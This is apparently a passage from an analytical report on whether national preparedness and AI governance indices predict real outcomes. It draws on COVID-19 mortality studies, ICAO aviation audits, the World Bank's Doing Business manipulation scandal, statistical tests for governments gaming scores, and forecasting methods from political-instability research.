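| Excess death rate, without adjustment | Correlation of 0.11 |
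| Ratio adjusted for age | Correlation of −0.39 |
| Ratio adjusted for age, with income in the model | 0.21 lower for every 5 index points |
| The same, using the WHO's excess deaths | 0.07 higher; no clear link |
| The same, using The Economist's excess deaths | 0.01 higher; no clear link |

The ratio's population-weighted worldwide average was 1.79, so a drop of 0.42 for every 10 index points is sizeable. For every 5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.06 to 0.37. Even with excess deaths as the measure, the correlation was still slightly positive. It turned negative, as expected, when the team adjusted for age.

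Correcting the counts mattered more for infections. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares reported cases with estimated infections, holding income constant. It finds no clear link between the GHS Index and reported cases 100 days after a country's first case. With estimated infections, a 10% higher score was associated with an infection rate 13.5% lower at 100 days and 9.1% lower at 300 days. Prepared countries had looked worse in the reported counts partly because they were better at finding cases.

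The date of the test also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) tracked the correlation between the index and death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The scores were the same throughout, so someone who tested the index in spring 2020 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who waited a year.

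Results also varied within a single country, depending on the period and the outcome measured. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) compared two American preparedness indices with deaths in the 50 states and Washington, DC. In the first of three periods in 2020, states with higher scores had more reported COVID-19 deaths. In the second, states with higher scores on one of the indices had fewer excess deaths.

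### Criticisms that survive the better data

Ledesma and colleagues answered the charge that the index pointed the wrong way. Several other objections are still strong.

Their result depends on whose death estimates they use. For countries that score below 40 on the GHS Index, IHME's figures are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia lack reliable death records, so IHME, the WHO and The Economist all fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and The Economist rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a post-mortem study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. That is a reasonable argument for higher estimates, but IHME's model predicts the missing deaths from other facts about a country. If those facts resemble what the index measures, some of the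 agreement between the index and IHME's estimates comes from the model.

Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's data and found no link, so the choice of data source cannot be the whole explanation. They split deaths into infections and fatality ratios, which may have hidden a modest effect on both, and they adjusted for more differences between countries.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided relying on modelled deaths by using 59 countries with complete monthly figures. They measured excess deaths against each country's trend from 2015 to 2019. Higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not significant in either group.

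Jang and colleagues conclude that the index reflects a country's general level of development more than it predicts deaths among similar countries. Their evidence for the link with development is stronger than their evidence that the index predicts poorly among similar countries. Even if the countries were split equally, each group would have only about 30, too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.49. The index may therefore have some predictive value among similar countries that the test missed.

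The index helped to separate rich countries from poorer ones, but the case of the United States suggests that it was a poor guide to which of two rich countries would have the lower death ratio. Among the 57 high-income countries in the Ledesma study, the United States had the highest preparedness score but only the 41st-lowest death ratio.

Risk environment, the most general category in the index, was also the best predictor. Its correlation with the death ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.34 for response and −0.29 for the health system, and it was the only category whose correlation held with all three sets of death estimates. One of its components, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 by itself, compared with −0.39 for the whole index. The Worldwide Governance Indicators already included a score of that name before the GHS Index existed. That score alone might have predicted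 deaths as well as the GHS Index did.

Ledesma and colleagues mostly used the 2021 edition of the index, whose researchers could already see how countries were coping with the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. Several of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index. The GHS Index website then announced that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had achieved lower death rates than less prepared ones. That claim is much stronger than the study's correlation of −0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

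### Plans, leaders and trust

The GHS Index records whether a country has a plan, a laboratory network or an emergency operations centre, but it cannot record whether a president will follow the plan. Bollyky and colleagues think the scores failed in large part because existing indices do not account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

Ledesma and colleagues give a similar account of the United States, where states adopted different control measures, early rules held up testing equipment, and officials gave mixed messages. They credit New Zealand's success to strong leadership, close coordination between institutions, and communication that won public support. These explanations are plausible, but researchers chose them after seeing the results. A useful predictor would have to measure the quality of leadership before a crisis, which is difficult because the government can change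 between the score and the emergency.

The 2021 edition of the index includes small components for public confidence in government and trust in medical advice. Higher confidence in government was associated with lower death ratios after adjusting for income, but trust in medical advice had no clear link. Bollyky and colleagues used different surveys and found clear links for trust in government and trust in other people, but not for trust in science. "Trust" is therefore too vague to add to an index unless the index specifies who trusts whom.

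Both teams note that the index was meant to find gaps in countries' capacities, not to predict how a pandemic would go. This is a fair defence of its creators, because a health ministry can use a list of missing laboratories even if the total score does not predict outcomes. But it does not justify citing the total as evidence that a country is safe.

### Aviation, where inspectors check the work

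Aviation safety has a much longer record of audits. For more than 25 years, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited how governments oversee airlines, airports, pilots and air traffic control. By the end of 2010 it had audited 93% of its member states.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how inspectors audit countries using standard questions in eight areas, such as airworthiness and accident investigation. Each question also belongs to one of eight "critical elements", which range from having an aviation law to fixing known safety problems. If the inspectors cannot get enough evidence that a country complies, they record a failure. A country's score, called *effective implementation*, is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, according to ICAO's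 *Safety Audit* (2016).

ICAO can check some corrections from its headquarters, mainly those to laws, regulations, policies and written procedures. Others require a visit. The results show why visits are worth the trouble:

| Part of the audit, 2022–2024 | Average score |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68.7% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63.2% |
| Continuing surveillance of airlines and others | 63.1% |
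| Resolving safety problems | 57.1% |

The last three rows show the weakest of the eight critical elements, all of which concern capacity or practice. A desk study that counted aviation laws would miss the areas where governments most often fall short.

Some evidence links the scores to accidents. ICAO reported that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", according to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. ICAO runs the audits, so independent tests are more persuasive. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as countries' compliance with ICAO standards rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used a model designed for counts and again found a relationship. They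 also found that fatality rates were related to GDP and population.

Competent governments may pass audits and also have better airports and richer airlines, so the audited oversight may not be what prevents accidents. But better audit results are associated with fewer accidents even without the elaborate corrections that the COVID-19 data required, and Spence checked whether wealth explained the association.

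Audits are especially useful where accidents are too rare to judge a country by its record. Suppose a small country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year, and that fatal accidents normally happen once in 4 million flights. Even if these airlines were five times as dangerous as normal, the chance of no fatal accident in five years would be

$$e^{-5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 / 4{,}000{,}000} = e^{-1.25} \approx 0.29$$

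Five years without an incident is weak evidence of how safe the country is. An audit can reveal that its inspectors are untrained, and data from other countries can show how much that affects safety.

Cybersecurity would be a closer comparison with AI, because attackers adapt and many victims don't report attacks. The ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index scores national efforts in five pillars, and the ITU reports that countries have improved on average since 2021. But a brief search in late 2026 found no sound test of the index against later security incidents. The index has had several editions, so the lack of a test can't be explained only by its being new.

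### When a preparedness score can predict

The pandemic and aviation cases suggest four conditions under which an index is more likely to predict outcomes. Two cases cannot prove a general rule, but there is a clear reason why each condition would help.

| Condition | COVID-19 | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is common | No, a single pandemic | Yes, across all countries together | Only for everyday harms |
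| Someone measures the outcome well | In some countries | Yes | Rarely |
| The score comes from an audit of practice | No, mostly public documents | Yes | No |
| The country controls its own exposure | Partly | Largely | Only for some uses |

When a hazard is common, chance averages out over many events. COVID-19 gave each country only one result, which depended on peculiarities of the virus. If it had mainly killed children, countries with young populations would have suffered most. The GHS Index appears to do better with familiar diseases. The Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand reports that the proportion of deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8% for each 10-point rise in the index, although income may explain part of this. AI-related fraud and wrongful arrests may be frequent enough for a similar test, but AI catastrophes are not.

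Harm from AI is harder to measure than harm from COVID-19 was. Researchers could estimate the pandemic's toll from excess deaths because many governments count deaths whatever the cause, and because COVID-19 killed enough people in a short time for the increase to stand out from the trend. There is no equivalent measure for AI incidents. Researchers could try to estimate "excess fraud" by comparing total losses with the trend before criminals had generative AI, but fraud also changes with the economy and policing, so a gradual rise due to AI would be hard to isolate.

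An audit of practice would be the easiest condition for governments to meet, since it requires inspectors rather than decades of data. AI indices rely mainly on public documents. The World Internet Conference assessment comes closest to an audit, but its researchers cannot inspect files at a regulator's office. ICAO counts missing evidence as a failure, which is fairer when inspectors can ask for unpublished records.

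The most basic limit on national AI scores is that countries don't fully control their exposure. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest death ratios in the Ledesma study. All three are island countries, which can close their borders more easily than Belgium can. The number of travellers arriving from China mattered more for detection times than preparation did. Aviation regulators have more control because they can ground an unsafe airline they license.

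Governments have that kind of control over AI mainly when their own agencies use it. An AI index is therefore most likely to predict harm if it is based on audits of how public agencies use AI and researchers compare the results with court findings against those agencies. In most countries, a single national score for preparedness against severe AI failures currently meets none of the four conditions.

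## How scores are gamed and how to detect it

Inspections have another advantage over public documents, which is that governments find them harder to game. A country's score can rise without any change in how it handles AI, and this can happen in four ways:

- The government produces the documents that an index counts, such as a strategy with no budget.
- It gives the assessors favourable information and leaves out the rest.
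- It presses or pays the publisher for a better result.
- The publisher changes its method in a way that moves the country up.

A country can also raise its score by improving its governance, which often looks the same as gaming to outsiders. A new AI law may be either, depending on whether anyone enforces it.

### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

The best-documented case is Doing Business, the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a firm. Employees complained in 2020 that managers had pressed them to alter results, and an internal audit confirmed that some data were wrong. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how this had happened. For their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more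 than three dozen current and former employees.

BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* gives the corrected results, which show what the changes did:

| Edition | Country | What staff altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Data on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes | 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | An extra point for legal rights; less time needed to comply with a new sales tax | Top of the list of most improved countries |
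| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Tax data, to match the Saudi change | Slightly higher score, still 16th |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Data that had shown a larger improvement | Missed the ten most improved countries |

Chinese officials had complained for months that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The World Bank was trying to raise capital at the time, and China was its third-largest shareholder, according to the Press Herald. On 16 October 2017 the Doing Business team approved a final report that put China 85th. China's score had improved, but similar countries had improved more.

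Over the next few days, the Bank's leaders and the team looked for a way to raise China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Machen and colleagues write that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The team also considered using only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have lifted rival countries.

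In the end, a few team leaders searched for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had a law like it. Three such changes added nearly one point to China's score, enough to move it up seven places to the rank it had held the year before.

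Outsiders have some chance of noticing a change of method because it affects many countries. A statistical test of the published scores would probably have missed a generous reading of one unusual law, which affects only one country. The alterations came to light because employees complained.

Machen and colleagues add that their findings do not imply improper conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their rankings. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by the time the investigation ended, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, as quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board later decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and she kept her job.

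Saudi Arabia bought advice from the Bank under a large set of contracts. After the country's disappointing result in the 2019 edition of Doing Business, Bank staff tried to make Doing Business a bigger part of that advice. The following year, a director told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. An employee went to Jordan and reported that its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Verdict treats the advisory contracts as a motive. For Azerbaijan, it reports a different motive, which several employees described as a senior official's "personal animus" against the country.

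The World Bank ended its Doing Business index in September 2021, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. A panel of outside economists that reviewed the index that year had advised the Bank to stop selling governments help with their scores.

Business Ready, the World Bank's successor to Doing Business, first appeared in 2024 with several safeguards against manipulation. It scores countries by topic and gives no overall rank, so governments have less to gain from gaming it. It combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, which are harder for a ministry to influence. The Bank also publishes detailed data and scoring rules so that outsiders can recalculate the results. Recalculation would expose a total that didn't match its component scores, but not a manager's decision, before publication, to use the convenient reading of an ambiguous law.

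### Whether rankings prompt real reform

In a statement about the altered data, the World Bank (2020) defended Doing Business as a valuable tool that helped countries "generate reform momentum". There is good evidence that governments responded to the ranking. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that they changed their business regulations because of it, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. The researchers also ran an experiment with American portfolio managers to test whether rankings affect how investors view a country, since fear of losing investment is one reason a government might care about its rank.

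Their main example is India, where agencies worked together for several years to raise the country's position and the government began ranking India's own states. Officials did change rules because of the ranking, and India climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 100th in the 2018 edition. But Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018), in *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise in Doing Business Rankings*, recalculated the results and attributed the climb mainly to changes in the index.

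The defence of rankings is therefore partly right. If an AI index gives points for requiring firms to report incidents, and a government passes such a law to earn the points, its motive doesn't matter much to the people the law protects. But Doshi and colleagues show only that rankings change regulation, not that they improve what firms experience. For AI, we would need evidence that laws passed to improve a ranking prevent harm.

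A score can become a worse predictor even when governments respond to it honestly. Suppose 20 countries have an AI strategy and 15 of them also have a working regulator. A forecaster who sees a strategy can assume a 75% chance of a working regulator. Then an index starts giving points for strategies, and 20 more countries publish one, but only three of them have a working regulator. The chance falls to 18 in 40, or 45%. Some of the new strategies may be useful, but having a strategy is now weaker evidence of a working regulator. Similarly, if scores were linked to harm before governments began competing for them, that link may not hold afterwards.

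### What is documented about AI indices

Levy Yeyati argues that governments redirect their AI policies towards whatever the indices reward, but his examples differ in strength.

Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of a government setting ranking targets. Its 2024 data and AI strategy includes the aim of ranking among the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and in the top ten of an open-data index. A year later, it ranked 15th in the readiness index. The targets do not show gaming, since the country could reach both by doing better work.

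Levy Yeyati also writes that the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. This claim about motive is harder to establish, because a government that wants a large AI industry would do the same things without a ranking.

His most direct example of gaming is that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible to index researchers, even when they had negligible budgets to carry them out. He calls this evidence "anecdotal" and does not name the countries or give the budgets. Investors and aid agencies also read English, so publishing in English is weak evidence of gaming by itself. A researcher could test the claim by comparing what each strategy promised to spend with what the government had spent two years later.

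The suggestion that perceived gaps in readiness partly motivated the EU's AI Act is weaker. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before the IMF's AI Preparedness Index or the AGILE Index existed, and those are the two indices in which he says the EU performs well. He also reports that Brazil and Chile invested in ethics and rights frameworks that did little for their ranks. Governments therefore do not always choose policies that raise their scores.

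Governments may overstate their safeguards when they report on themselves. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores countries on their answers to a survey. All the participating countries reported having some safeguard for government AI, but only 14 of 36 reported requiring a risk assessment before agencies start using a system. This is mildly reassuring, because governments trying to look good could have claimed to require assessments too.

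Oxford Insights, which publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, also advises governments. Its projects include work for Bulgaria's e-government ministry and for Kenya's government with the United Nations Development Programme. Like the World Bank in its dealings with Saudi Arabia, it both scores governments and sells them services. Nothing published suggests that clients receive better scores. Oxford Insights could help outsiders check this by listing its government clients beside the ranking, so that they could compare clients' changes in score with those of similar countries.

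### Egypt's 14 places

Rises in the 2025 edition of the readiness index are hard to interpret. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt climbed from 65th to 51st, and that its communications minister credited the country's work on AI, including a new national strategy. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes Kazakhstan's rise of 16 places to better policies, infrastructure and use of AI, in a year when the country passed its first comprehensive AI law and created an AI ministry.

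The index itself changed in the same year. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars, according to The Tashkent Times, while the 2025 edition has 69 in six. Both news reports also use the December 2025 figures, which Oxford Insights replaced in January:

| | 2024 edition | 2025, first version | 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries ranked | 188 | 195 | 195 |
| Egypt's rank | 65 | 51 | 52 |
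| Egypt's score | 55.6 | 57.5 | At least 58.9 |
| Kazakhstan's rank | 76 | 60 | 58 |

The corrected score for Egypt is an inference. In their corrected report, Iida and colleagues place Türkiye 53rd with 58.91 points, so Egypt in 52nd must have at least as many. Correcting the errors therefore added 1.4 points or more to Egypt's score, compared with a rise of 1.9 points between the 2024 edition and the first version. (Some errors may remain, because the corrected report puts New Zealand 37th in its table and 38th in its text.)

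Let $x$ be the score Egypt would have received in 2024 under the 2025 method. The change that the newspapers reported then has two parts:

$$57.5 - 55.6 = \underbrace{(57.5 - x)}_{\text{change in Egypt}} + \underbrace{(x - 55.6)}_{\text{change in method}}$$

The published totals are consistent with either an improvement or a decline in Egypt. If $x$ is 54, Egypt improved by 3.5 points, but the new method offset part of the gain. If $x$ is 59, Egypt got worse by 1.5 points, but the new method raised its score by more than that.

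The new method may have been stricter. Only four of the ten highest-ranked countries in the Middle East and Africa scored higher than in 2024, and most of the region's leading governments are unlikely to have become less ready for AI in a single year. If the method was also stricter for Egypt, the country's real improvement was larger than 1.9 points. But the new method could have lowered the Gulf states' scores and raised Egypt's, so this evidence is inconclusive.

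Egypt's pillar scores look suspicious at first. Egypt scores a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity, matched only by Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom, while Switzerland, which ranks 26th overall, scores 39. But about 80 countries score higher than Egypt on Public Sector Adoption, the pillar closest to everyday practice.

A government that wrote documents just to raise its index score would score high on policy and low on adoption, but so would one that had just adopted a serious strategy and had not yet had time to carry it out. China also has this gap, with 92.5 for Policy Capacity and 49.0 for Public Sector Adoption, probably because of its limited transparency. Kazakhstan does well on adoption (73.6) but scores only 37.4 for Resilience, the pillar that includes preparing for security risks, compared with a world average of about 48.

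Separating Egypt's progress from the change in method would take three steps:

1. Score the facts from both years under the 2025 rules, for every country, since a rank depends on what the others did.
2. Repeat this under the 2024 rules. If Egypt rises under only one set of rules, its rise depends on what the index counts.
3. Look for evidence of practice behind any rise that remains, such as whether agencies spent the strategy's budget.

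Researchers may be unable to complete the first step if nobody recorded the 2024 facts for the new indicators. They could still compare the parts that the two editions share. *Data Critique* lists the outside datasets behind the 2024 scores, which include measures of mobile connectivity and telecommunications infrastructure. If Egypt's entries in the shared datasets barely changed, its rise came from the new indicators or from new documents.

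### Tests for gaming

The most useful test compares a country's AI documents with its agencies' practice over several years. Suppose Arden's score for AI documents rises from 30 to 70 while the share of its agencies that assess their algorithms stays at 10%. This means little after one year, because officials need time to hire staff and write procedures, but after three years it is a reasonable ground for suspicion. The suspicion is stronger if half the agencies in countries that passed similar laws at the same time now do assessments.

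A measure of practice has to match the rule it is used to check. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, finds that officials often use AI informally and that access has outpaced formal guidance. More AI use in ministries would therefore be poor evidence that a national strategy was working. Castro's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* likewise finds uneven progress in turning government strategies into everyday practice.

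Another sign is *bunching*, where an unusual number of countries sit just above the point at which they earn credit. Suppose an index gives points to governments that spend at least $10 million a year on AI safety, and 16 countries spend between $9 million and $11 million. If the threshold had no influence, roughly half of them would be on each side. The chance of finding 14 or more of the 16 above it would be

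$$\frac{120 + 16 + 1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.002$$

But governments like round numbers, so a researcher should check whether countries also bunch at $20 million, where no points are at stake. Bunching in the final scores is weaker evidence of gaming. On Policy Capacity, 18 countries score exactly zero and 11 score exactly 15.5. No government would aim for 15.5, so this bunching presumably reflects a coarse scoring scale.

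Timing can also reveal gaming. A country that publishes 24 AI documents in two years averages one a month, so eight in the month before an index stops collecting evidence would be unusual. Governments also save announcements for summits and budgets, so researchers should compare that month with the same month in years without a deadline, and with documents published on topics the index doesn't cover. The test works only if the government knew the deadline beforehand.

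Researchers can also compare official accounts with those of people who deal with the system. For business regulation, surveys of firms showed that legal waiting times were a poor guide to actual waits. For AI, researchers could ask benefit claimants whether anyone told them that an algorithm had assessed their case, then compare the answers with the government's claim that agencies always tell claimants. A gap may come from ignorance or bad record-keeping, but innocent explanations are less plausible if it widens just after a government sets a ranking target.

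None of these tests would have caught the changes to China's data, which were made inside the publisher. Detecting changes like these requires a record of every edit. In 2017 the team unlocked its data tables after approving the final report. A public log of changes made after approval, with a name and a reason for each, would have exposed the problem at once. When a publisher changes its method, it can release the ranking under both the old and new rules to show who gains.

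A failed test is a reason to investigate a government further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the government is gaming the index. Suppose 10 of 135 governments are gaming an index, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 8 governments correctly and 12 or 13 wrongly, so most of the flagged governments would be honest.

### What secret indicators would cost

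If governments target whatever an index counts, its publisher could keep some indicators secret, or choose a different set each year after the deadline for evidence has passed. Governments would then do better to improve their AI governance broadly than to polish a few documents.

If the indicators were secret, however, outsiders could not recalculate a score, and a ministry that wanted to improve honestly would not know what to fix. Secrecy would also shift power to the publisher. In the Doing Business scandal, managers at the World Bank, which published the index, altered data that outsiders could inspect after publication, and hidden indicators would have made this easier.

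Rotating indicators are better in this respect, because the publisher can reveal each year's choice afterwards. The cost is noise. Suppose the publisher has 100 possible indicators, on which a country's results typically vary by 30 points around its average, and uses a random 30 of them each year. The luck of the draw then gives the score a standard error of

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{30}} \times \sqrt{\frac{100 - 30}{99}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

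It is about 6.5 points for a change between two years with separate draws. Egypt's rise of 1.9 points would be too small to distinguish from noise, as would the gains from most genuine reforms.

A publisher could instead keep the rules public and have an inspector investigate a random sample of each government's claims, for example by asking a regulator for its case files. If a government makes 100 claims and five are false, checking 20 at random has a 68% chance of catching at least one. Honest governments would lose only some time, and outsiders could still recalculate every score.

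## Using governance scores in forecasts of AI risk

Even a score that no government has gamed helps a forecaster only if it separates countries that will have safety problems from countries that won't. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI index does this. Political scientists have used a few simple facts about each country to predict which ones would have civil wars or coups, though they overstated their success at first.

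### Four facts that forecast political instability

The Political Instability Task Force is a group of academics whose work the CIA funds. It forecasts civil wars, genocides, the collapse of states and sudden turns away from democracy. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tested a large number of possible warning signs and kept four:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
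- infant mortality, compared with the world average;
- major armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries;
- severe discrimination by the state against at least one minority.

"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" compared 117 outbreaks of instability with stable countries from the same region and year, using data from two years before each outbreak. Its model classified about 80% of both groups correctly. Another model, based on income, population, mountainous terrain and other factors, classified about 71% correctly on the same data. Income became statistically insignificant once the first model's four variables were included, so those variables showed incremental validity, which no one has yet tested for AI indices.

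The political scientist James Vreeland suspected that the model might have been using violence to forecast violence, because the regime categories take some low-level violence into account, such as intimidation of voters. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of protest and violence, and the effect of regime type did not change significantly.

They then imitated real forecasting. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they fitted the model to earlier data and ranked countries by risk, using facts from two years before. This gave 1,246 combinations of country and year:

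| Estimated risk | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Share with instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 7.2% |
| All others | 3 | 992 | 0.3% |

### What high accuracy means when events are rare

The model was right in 81% of these cases. An analyst who forecast "stable" for every country in every year would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed every war and coup. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge forecasts of rare events.

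The last column of the table is more useful. Instability was about 24 times as common in the top fifth as elsewhere, which is impressive for a model based on only four facts. But 13 of every 14 warnings were still false alarms. A foreign ministry could use the model to choose 25 countries to watch each year, but not to conclude that any one of them was likely to collapse.

The test was also a little easier than real forecasting. Goldstone and colleagues fitted the model each year using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four facts after seeing most of the period. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the years of the test, and that it did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, do not fully explain the decline. The causes of instability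 seem to change over time, and the causes of AI harm may well change faster, so one successful test of an AI index would not show that the index will keep predicting well.

### When a 72% risk was really 11%

The task force's earlier work had a more basic error. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng 2001) found that the task force's probabilities were too high and its claims of forecasting success exaggerated. For example, it reported a 72% chance of failure for Brazil and 45% for Somalia, but its model, correctly interpreted, implied 11% and 4% (King 2005, *State Failure*).

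The error came from the way the task force selected its data. It used every failure but only a sample of the stable cases, which saves a lot of work but makes failure look common. Suppose there were 100 failures and 6,000 stable cases in the world, and researchers keep all the failures but only 300 of the stable cases. Each stable case in the data then stands for 20 real ones. If a country's profile matches 72 failures and 28 stable cases, its risk appears to be 72%. The correct figure is

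$$\frac{72}{72 + 28 \times 20} \approx 0.11$$

The same correction reduces a probability of 45% to 4%. The uncorrected model's probabilities are wrong, but it can still rank countries correctly because the correction does not change their order.

Researchers could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If they studied 50 governments that had an AI scandal and 50 that hadn't, their sample would make scandals look far too likely. To correct the figures, they would need to know the true rate of scandals, which is hard to estimate because many governments can hide theirs.

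Corrected probabilities also help in deciding when to issue a warning. The task force's cut-off for a warning corresponded to a true risk of about 1.6%. Warning at that level makes sense if missing a failure is about 60 times as bad as raising a false alarm. King and Zeng note that people living in the countries at risk might put the ratio higher than 60.

### Base rates and the Brier score

A *base rate* is how often an event happens in a group as a whole. It is the natural starting point for a forecast, and a governance score is useful if it makes forecasts more accurate than the base rate alone. The *Brier score* measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower Brier score means the forecasts were more accurate.

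Suppose that courts in 20% of countries will rule next year that a public agency used AI unlawfully. A forecaster who says 20% for every country gets

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.2)^2 + 0.8 \times (0 - 0.2)^2 = 0.160$$

Suppose a governance score splits the countries into equal halves, and the rate is 12% in the high-scoring half and 28% in the low-scoring half. A forecaster who uses those rates gets 0.1056 for the first half and 0.2016 for the second. The average is 0.1536, a 4% improvement.

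The task force's model makes a similarly small improvement by the same measure. With the rates in the table above, it improves on the base rate by 4.6%, even though it separates countries much more sharply than the invented governance score does. When an event is very rare, the base rate alone gives a low Brier score, which leaves little room for improvement. Forecasters should therefore look at both the Brier score and how much the risk differs between groups.

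### Which AI questions depend on national governance

National governance has much more influence on some AI risks than on others:

| Question | How much a national score could help | Better evidence than the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Will a government deploy an AI system that violates rights? | Quite a lot, because the government decides | Past cases, independent courts, legal limits on police and welfare agencies |
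| Will a country report or contain an incident quickly? | Somewhat | Reporting duties, a regulator's power to stop a system, practice exercises |
| How many incidents will a database record? | Not much, and the direction is unclear | Past counts, AI use, the local press, the database's rules |
| Will a frontier system cause a global catastrophe? | Hardly at all | The leading developers and the governments that can restrain them |

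In the Global Index on Responsible AI, 26% of countries have a documented case of unacceptable government use of AI. This figure is a rough starting point for forecasting rights violations, but it is not the chance of a new case next year.

Reporting and containment depend a lot on who runs the system that fails. In the Hugging Face break-in, the companies involved handled both. A regulator's powers matter more when the failure is in a hospital or a power grid.

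Last year's count of recorded incidents is probably a better guide to this year's count than any governance score. Better governance can raise or lower the number recorded.

Every country would share the outcome of a global catastrophe. If a frontier system built in California caused a pandemic, high-scoring countries would not be safe while low-scoring ones suffered, so there would be no difference for the scores to predict. An average of 135 national scores is therefore almost irrelevant to the probability of such an event, which could depend heavily on the precautions at a few companies and the policies of the governments that oversee them.

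The Future Society's *Research and Insights* reports that thirty countries and the European Union have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. An index could reasonably give each of them a point, but for a forecast of catastrophe, an endorsement from a country with no frontier developer matters much less than a verifiable commitment from a country with several.

There are also no past cases to fit a model to, though this does not make estimates impossible. Gelman, King and Boscardin argue in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* that statisticians can contribute even then. Their example is the chance that a single vote decides an election. Past winning margins show how often elections come close to a tie, but AI has no comparable scale for measuring how close the Hugging Face breach came to a catastrophe.

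Forecasters therefore rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely it is that, by 2050, more than 10% of the world's people will die within five years in a catastrophe related to AI. The median estimate was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Even a much better governance index would probably matter less to these estimates than the speed of AI progress.

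### Using components instead of totals

The task force's model also shows why a forecaster should take a total score apart. The usual measure of democracy was a 21-point scale called Polity. Goldstone and colleagues found that countries in the middle of the scale had little in common, so they went back to two of its components: how a country chooses its leaders, and how openly people compete in politics. They used these to define their five types of regime:

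| Type of regime | Odds of instability, compared with a full autocracy |
|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6 times |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6 times |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 times |
| Full democracy | No clear difference |

*Factionalism* here means bitter, winner-take-all competition between rival blocs. Countries at both ends of the scale were relatively stable, while one group in the middle was extremely unstable. A forecast in which each extra point of democracy made a country slightly safer would have missed this pattern.

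Total scores can mislead in AI too. The Netherlands ranks fifth in the Global Index on Responsible AI even after receiving the maximum penalty for unacceptable government uses of AI. The cases behind that penalty are probably the most useful facts in the index for forecasting whether the Dutch government will misuse AI again, even if Dutch openness made them easier to find.

A forecaster learns more from asking whether any official can legally order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, and how quickly, than from asking whether a country has an AI law. The relevant power may come from other legislation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A forecaster who looked only for AI laws would have missed this power.

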